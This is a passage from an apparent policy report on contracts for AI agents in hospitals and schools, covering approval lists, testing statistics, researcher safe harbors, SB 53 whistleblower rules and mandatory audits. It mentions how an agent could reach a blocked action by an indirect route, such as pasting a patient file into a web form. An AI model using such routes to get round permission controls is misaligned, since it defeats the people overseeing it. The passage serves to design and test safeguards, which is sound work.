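| Remedy | If the vendor breaches any of these clauses, the hospital may turn off the agent, end the contract without charge and recover fees for the affected period. |

Without the list of actions, a vendor could argue that a particular action was not risky. A school's list would be different and might include messaging someone outside the school, sharing a student's record, changing a grade or buying something. The school would also need to specify that a staff member, not the student using the agent, gives the approval.

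The enforcement clause is based on Yan's study of Claude Code, which found that few of the safety rules users wrote had a control that could enforce them. Software that blocks an action can still miss an indirect route to the same result. For example, it might block the agent from emailing a patient's file but not from pasting the contents into a web form. The hospital's testers should try several routes to each listed action.

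The clause on automated checks covers the kind of change Anthropic made when auto mode became Claude Code's default. Anthropic had some evidence that the new default stopped more dangerous commands than people did, so a contract that only prohibited "weaker" safeguards might have allowed the change, even if a hospital needed a named employee to approve each medication order.

A prompt also doesn't guarantee that the employee will think before approving. The hospital should probably keep its list short, so staff see fewer prompts and have more reason to read each one.

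By the arithmetic for clean tests, the testers need 300 independent attempts without a failure to support the vendor's stated rate. If one attempt fails, they need about 475 in total, with no further failures. The contract should set these rules in advance so that neither side can keep testing until it gets the result it wants.

The hospital may decide that 1% is too high. If the agent attempts 2,000 listed actions a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 actions without approval. For medication orders, the hospital could require that no order goes through without approval. It could also ask to inspect the permission code, since 300 tests without a failure cannot show that the failure rate is zero.

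Few hospitals could get all these terms from a large AI developer. Many will buy from a software company that uses another developer's model, and that company cannot promise to keep the model unchanged unless the developer agrees. At a minimum, the software company can name the developer and promise to pass on notices of changes and incidents. Hospitals that buy as a group will have more bargaining power. If the vendor still refuses to support its claim about permission, the hospital can give the agent read-only access, which would prevent most of the listed actions.

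### Protection for testers and access to data

A contract protects only the testers the customer appoints. Independent researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action if a vendor decides they broke its terms. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, recommended a safe harbor for researchers who test AI systems, but SB 53 does not include one.

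Attackers could pose as researchers to gain a safe harbor's protection. The safe harbor could deal with much of this risk by covering only people who avoid real users' data, stop once they have enough evidence, and report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. The vendor could still block an account during an apparent attack, but it would have to restore the account if the tester had followed the rules. Common Sense Media's tests with fictional teenagers would be easy to protect on these terms. Tests that look for ways to get nerve-agent instructions would need stricter limits on publication.

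Testers also cannot learn from their own accounts how often a safeguard fails for other users. For example, only OpenAI has the full record of ChatGPT's parental alerts. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, and a similar rule could cover AI products. Users' conversations are too sensitive to hand over freely, but researchers could get counts, or run approved calculations in a secure enclave without seeing individual messages.

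### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a claim is false long before a tester can prove it. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to managers. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it.

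This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that a published test result was false would not qualify. Neither would a contractor hired to attack the model, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), in the San Francisco Public Press, criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

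California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers if risk is part of their job. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but they may have little protection if they report a serious danger that breaks no law. Extending SB 53's protection to contractors and all employees would place little burden on vendors and would not require them to publish trade secrets.

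### Whether audits should be mandatory

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a good argument for mandatory audits. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, could investigate only because OpenAI gave them access. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited their investigation to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity earlier. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded. An auditor with a legal right to all necessary materials could more easily have refused those limits.

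State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he has an obvious interest in defending the bill. It would have required annual audits, but nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the problem in time.

Cost is a weak objection for the companies these laws cover. Brundage and colleagues' upper estimate for a limited audit, their lowest assurance level, is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The same audit could ruin a startup that sells a homework assistant to schools, so a sensible rule for smaller vendors would require much less, such as publishing the evidence behind any figure they advertise.

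Trade secrets and security are more serious concerns. An auditor may see unreleased models, details of training methods and weaknesses the company has not fixed. METR's near-misses with attackers show that evaluators can become targets too. The earlier version of the Illinois bill allowed companies to restrict note-taking and copying and to make auditors work on site. These rules would reduce the risk of a leak but could make it hard for an auditor to rerun a company's analysis or keep evidence for a disputed finding.
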